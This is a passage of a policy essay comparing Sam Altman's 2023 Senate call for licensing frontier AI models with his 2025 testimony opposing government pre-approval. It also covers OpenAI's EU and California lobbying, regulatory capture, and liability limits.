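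*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the spread of models. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is in use, and that copies can then spread beyond anyone's control, so the best time to check a model is before release. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce compliance, which could include licences. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper isn't independent evidence for the company's proposal, though the argument about timing doesn't depend on who made it.

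The disagreement is partly about how much a delay helps. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software, and others can copy it a year later. Licensing could only delay criminals from getting the ability, but hospitals could use the year to repair their software. If nobody uses the time, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that little has been gained. A delay may give less protection against a pathogen, because a vaccine might take longer than a year, but the harm it postpones is also much worse.

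Capture can also leave an industry with too little regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These counts show which channels the experts had in mind, but they don't measure how often capture happens or how much each channel matters.

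Still, the finding makes it hard to use capture as an argument for leaving companies alone. A licensing agency might come to serve the companies, but they already write many of the rules under a voluntary system. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and technology executives signed a commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for enormous public stock offerings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

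### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is a more specific reason for suspicion. In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had asked officials in 2022 for lighter treatment under the AI Act. The act would impose strict testing, documentation and human oversight duties on systems it classed as "high risk". In a paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that could have classed systems as high risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work, saying the act's labelling rules were enough.

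OpenAI wanted the European rules to depend on how a model was used, which was close to the position Montgomery took in Washington. Eight months later, Altman asked the Senate to require licences for models themselves. The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the future models he wanted to license. But the European rules were about to become law and would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the American licence was only a suggestion.

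The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 gave the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, a shorter list of duties instead of treating all general-purpose systems as high risk. These duties included assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. Perrigo showed that OpenAI had asked for something like this, but other companies, including Google and Microsoft, had lobbied in the same direction, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the draft. OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had requested its comments, that these concerned an earlier draft, and that it had since spoken publicly about how the technology was advancing.

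The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, was stricter on the most capable models than 2023 reporting might suggest. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but a developer doesn't need a licence to release one.

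### Could the government run it?

Blumenthal had worried about agencies without money or expertise. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, argues that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can all fail because nobody knows how to measure what the rule demands, or because the government lacks the people to enforce it. Licensing suffers badly from both problems. An agency that can't judge safety will either approve almost everything, giving the public false confidence, or refuse models for poor reasons.

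One reply is that the government doesn't need all the expertise in one place. An aide to the committee's Democrats told Roll Call that national security staff might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. That seems sensible, since the first test often requires secret knowledge and much of the research on the second happens outside government. But officials would still have to decide what to do when the testers disagreed.

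Expertise is also little use if officials can't report what they find. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which was supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who controlled a licensing agency in this way could delay a disliked company's licence or approve a friend's model. This danger differs from capture by industry, and a larger budget wouldn't fix it. Cruz's wish for "independent judges" may partly answer it, though he gave few details.

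### Would lawsuits be enough?

Hawley had preferred lawsuits to an agency, but Marcus had thought lawsuits too slow. They also may not cover very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the developer has only $500 billion, its expected loss in court is at most one thousandth of that, or $500 million. A company considering only lawsuits would therefore spend far too little on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a good reason to have rules that apply before release. This reason applies much less to the chatbot harms that senators described in 2023, because a company could usually afford to pay for them.

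Testing and lawsuits can also support each other. Someone who sues an AI company has to show what the model did and often what the developer knew, and a record of safety tests could help prove both. Under the 2025 bill, though, the government's tests would be classified, so an injured person might never see the results.

Hawley no longer treats pre-release testing and liability as alternatives. In September 2026 he called for mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds, and said he would also introduce a bill to make AI companies liable.

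## What Altman said in 2025, and how far he had changed his position

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, opened by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with the "command and control policies of Europe". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All four witnesses ran companies that sold AI or the equipment for it, and none took the role of critic that Marcus had in 2023.

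### The exchange with Cruz

Several Democrats had spoken in favour of standards, a term Cruz said was often a "code word for regulations". He asked how much it would hurt America's chances if it followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), quotes Altman's answer: "I think that would be disastrous." Altman spoke mostly about computing power, algorithms, training data and the danger that people would choose a foreign product if rules held American ones back, and said little about approval itself. Su and Smith agreed with him, and Smith also warned against "preapproval requirements" in the states.

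Tech Policy Press, which published a transcript the next day, summarised Altman as saying it would be disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. But Cruz had asked about government pre-approval, and a developer can vet its own model without that. Altman told the committee that OpenAI vetted its own models.

Cruz's question was also misleading about Europe. The EU AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest general-purpose models but doesn't require them to wait for approval. It does require a check before sale for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In most cases the company does this check itself, but some products, including many medical devices, need a certificate from an outside body.

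Altman made a similar mistake when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked him what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had an in-joke about launching a great new thing "not available in the EU", because of the "long process before a model can go out" there. In Berlin that February, he had said he wanted to launch products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere (Dawn, *Altman warns regulation may retard AI growth in Europe*, 2025). The delays were real, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, three months after the hearing. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blamed the EU's privacy law, which is a more likely cause.

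Right after Cruz's question, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side of the committee, was proposing "European style preapproval". He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no. Altman thought some policy was good, but he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He added that people wanted products that were generally safe, and that they don't think about testing an aeroplane themselves when they board it.

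Schatz liked the example, but it works against Altman's answer to Cruz. Passengers can trust an airliner partly because the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify its design before an airline can carry them in it, which is a strict form of prior approval.

None of the twenty-two senators who attended asked Altman about his 2023 licensing proposal, and it did not come up in the written questions afterwards. Schatz mentioned the earlier testimony in writing, but only to ask about OpenAI's corporate structure. Altman therefore never had to reconcile the two positions to the Senate.

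### The two testimonies compared

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence | Prior government approval would be "disastrous" |
| Tests before release | A model must pass specific tests | OpenAI tests its own models and works voluntarily with government testers |
| Outside testing | Independent experts should audit models against the standards | External testers are "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |
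| Standards | Government should bring experts together to write them | Industry should work them out first, and government can then adopt them |
| Which risks | Future models above a threshold of capability | A "risk-based approach" makes sense |
| State laws | No proposal to override them | One light-touch federal framework |
| China | A reason to be careful in designing the agency | A main reason not to slow American companies down |

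Altman reversed his position on licensing. He still supported outside testing but no longer asked for a law requiring it. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether independent evaluations by qualified people, "done voluntarily", could help confirm a company's own results. Altman said outside testers had found many things OpenAI had missed. Because Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary checks, it is unclear from the answer whether Altman would still have accepted compulsory ones.

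Altman was less keen on government standards than the other witnesses. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set them, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was more supportive in his written answers, saying he wanted NIST to improve the science of measuring what models can do and to help reconcile different countries' rules for frontier models. He also called OpenAI's work with the government's AI Safety Institute a good model for "a voluntary partnership". Under this plan, NIST would still write the tests, but a company that failed one could release its model anyway.

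Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat, described her bill with John Thune on the riskiest uses of AI outside defence. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would have created a certification regime. Klobuchar then asked Altman whether a risk-based approach was the best way to set guardrails, and he said it made a lot of sense to him. His answer was too general to count as support for the bill, but it brought him closer to the approach Montgomery had defended in 2023, when Altman was asking for a licence for the model itself.

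In a written question, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether the law should ban superhuman persuasion by AI. This question came closest to testing Altman's old proposal, because in 2023 he had named persuasion as one of two capabilities that might require a model to be licensed. Altman replied that OpenAI's tools gave people freedom to learn and create, that its systems had robust guardrails, and that it designed its models not to "have an agenda". He didn't say whether there should be a ban or any other rule.

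Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noticed how little Altman said about safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. He did say in his prepared statement that AGI would create new risks and wouldn't reach its full potential unless it was safe, and he told John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that the technology called for "humility and some caution". But he proposed no regulation alongside either remark.

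The AGI timeline in the same prepared statement is the hardest part to reconcile with Altman's 2023 position. In 2023 he had told Hirono that the licence was meant for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, said OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. By his own earlier reasoning, the time for a licence was now much closer, but in the statement he asked instead for more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers.

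### From California to Washington, 2024 and 2025

Altman's company had begun opposing regulation well before the 2025 hearing. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

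OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that month to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of California. He also argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their implications for national security. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised any provision of the bill, and that he too would prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

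At the 2025 hearing, Cruz said SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". The first claim is wrong, because the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. The DMV comparison is an exaggeration, because developers would have had to share their safety plans with the state but would not have needed its consent to go ahead. The AI blogger thezvi complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that people at the hearing routinely mischaracterised the bill.

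Kwon's letter doesn't contradict Altman's 2023 testimony, which asked for a federal agency, since OpenAI could want federal regulation and still oppose regulation by California. That summer the company also endorsed a Senate bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, and in August it agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. But this testing was voluntary, and by then OpenAI was no longer pressing for licensing.

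In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI bills, citing competition from China (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). At the time, there was no federal law to replace them.

Altman explained his change of mind at the TED conference in April, a month before the hearing, when TED's head, Chris Anderson, raised the 2023 licensing proposal on stage. Altman said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought licensing was quite the right policy. He still believed that very advanced models needed external safety testing, but suggested that the companies might set up the testing framework themselves.

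Later that month he spoke at IAPP's privacy conference in Washington. He said it was too early for AI privacy rules because nobody could predict the problems, and that the right thing was to "respond very quickly as the problems emerge", according to The Record's *Sam Altman*. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted this at the May hearing and objected that biased algorithms were already harming people who applied for mortgages and jobs.

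Part of this idea was already in Altman's 2023 written testimony, which said that OpenAI couldn't anticipate every abuse of a model and had to learn from how people used it. At that time he treated this as a reason to release models gradually, in addition to testing them first. Waiting for problems may be tolerable with privacy, where a company can often correct its practice after a complaint. But it is a poor way to deal with a model that can help someone make a pathogen, which was his other example of a capability that should require a licence.

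### After the hearing

Altman told Lummis it would be "quite bad" for companies to face 50 sets of state rules. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states, or some other form of federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides or blocks state laws. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great to him.

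House Republicans were then trying to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without putting any federal rules in their place. This went further than the single framework Altman had described. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. In August, three months after Altman had agreed with Cruz about Europe's approach to regulation, the company urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed that code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The two positions are compatible, since the code doesn't involve prior approval, but they show that Cruz's question had little to do with the rules OpenAI actually faced in Europe.

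### Why he changed

Altman attributes the change to learning how government works. This is plausible, because he had spent two years dealing with governments around the world and gave the same reason at TED and to Schatz. But he didn't say what he had learned or from which government. Senators had also warned him in 2023 that Congress might regulate badly and that industries tend to capture their regulators, and he had asked for an agency anyway. His explanation also doesn't account for how far he moved. Someone who had come to fear a slow agency could have asked for a deadline on its decisions, or kept the compulsory audits and dropped the licence.

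Competition with China was the reason raised most often at the hearing. Altman said America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and senators put it at two to six months. If the lead is six months and an agency takes four months to approve a model, foreign customers get the American model only two months before a Chinese equivalent. The developer could work on its next model while waiting, so it would lose less time in research than in sales. Altman would answer that products improve because people use them, so losing sales would set back research too.

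This is a real drawback of licensing, but Altman knew about it in 2023. He had warned that an agency might slow American industry and let China move ahead, and he called American leadership "critical" in his opening statement (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), but he still wanted licensing. The obvious new development was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model and app had alarmed investors in January 2025. When Cruz asked how big a deal it was, Altman said, "Not a huge deal." It is hard to see how China could have changed his mind about licensing if its most famous advance hadn't impressed him much.

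OpenAI's business had changed a lot more. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users by May 2025, and the company was leading Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. Goldman reported that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's staff worked in sales and that half of those who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer. A delayed release would cost OpenAI much more than it would have in 2023. Altman partly acknowledged this commercial interest, telling Schmitt that he was "talking my book a little bit" when he stressed the importance of winning with products.

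Commercial interest is hard to rely on as an explanation, though, because critics had also used it to explain Altman's opposite position in 2023, when they suspected him of wanting licensing to keep out smaller rivals. Both suspicions could be right if OpenAI saw licensing as useful when it was far ahead and as a burden once Google and others had caught up. But nobody has produced a document or witness showing that OpenAI reasoned this way.

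The politics had changed too. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Altman had stood beside him to announce Stargate, and the committee's chairman was calling even official guidance documents "something out of Orwell". thezvi's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Smith's answer supports that guess, since Microsoft had also called for licences for the most powerful models in 2023. The two executives are unlikely to have independently reached the same conclusion about government at the same time, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and the companies may have coordinated.

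The new administration can't fully explain Altman's change of position, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before Trump won the 2024 election. Biden was president both then and in May 2023, when Altman called for licensing.

The least charitable explanation is that Altman never expected the 2023 proposal to bind him. He left the threshold, the tests and the grounds for withdrawing a licence undecided, and he exempted every model OpenAI was then selling. But he also repeated the request in writing five weeks after the hearing and argued for an even stronger international authority, which was more than he needed to do if the proposal was only a gesture. No licensing bill reached a vote, so he never had to choose whether to support one.

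OpenAI's response to laws that were close to passing is better evidence of Altman's motives than anything he said about them. The company asked the EU for lighter treatment in 2022 and opposed California's bill in 2024. In 2023, when Congress had no bill before it, Altman asked for licensing, the strictest rule of all. These are only two cases, and OpenAI had reasonable arguments in both. But it lobbied the EU before Altman testified, so nothing he learned after testifying can explain that lobbying.
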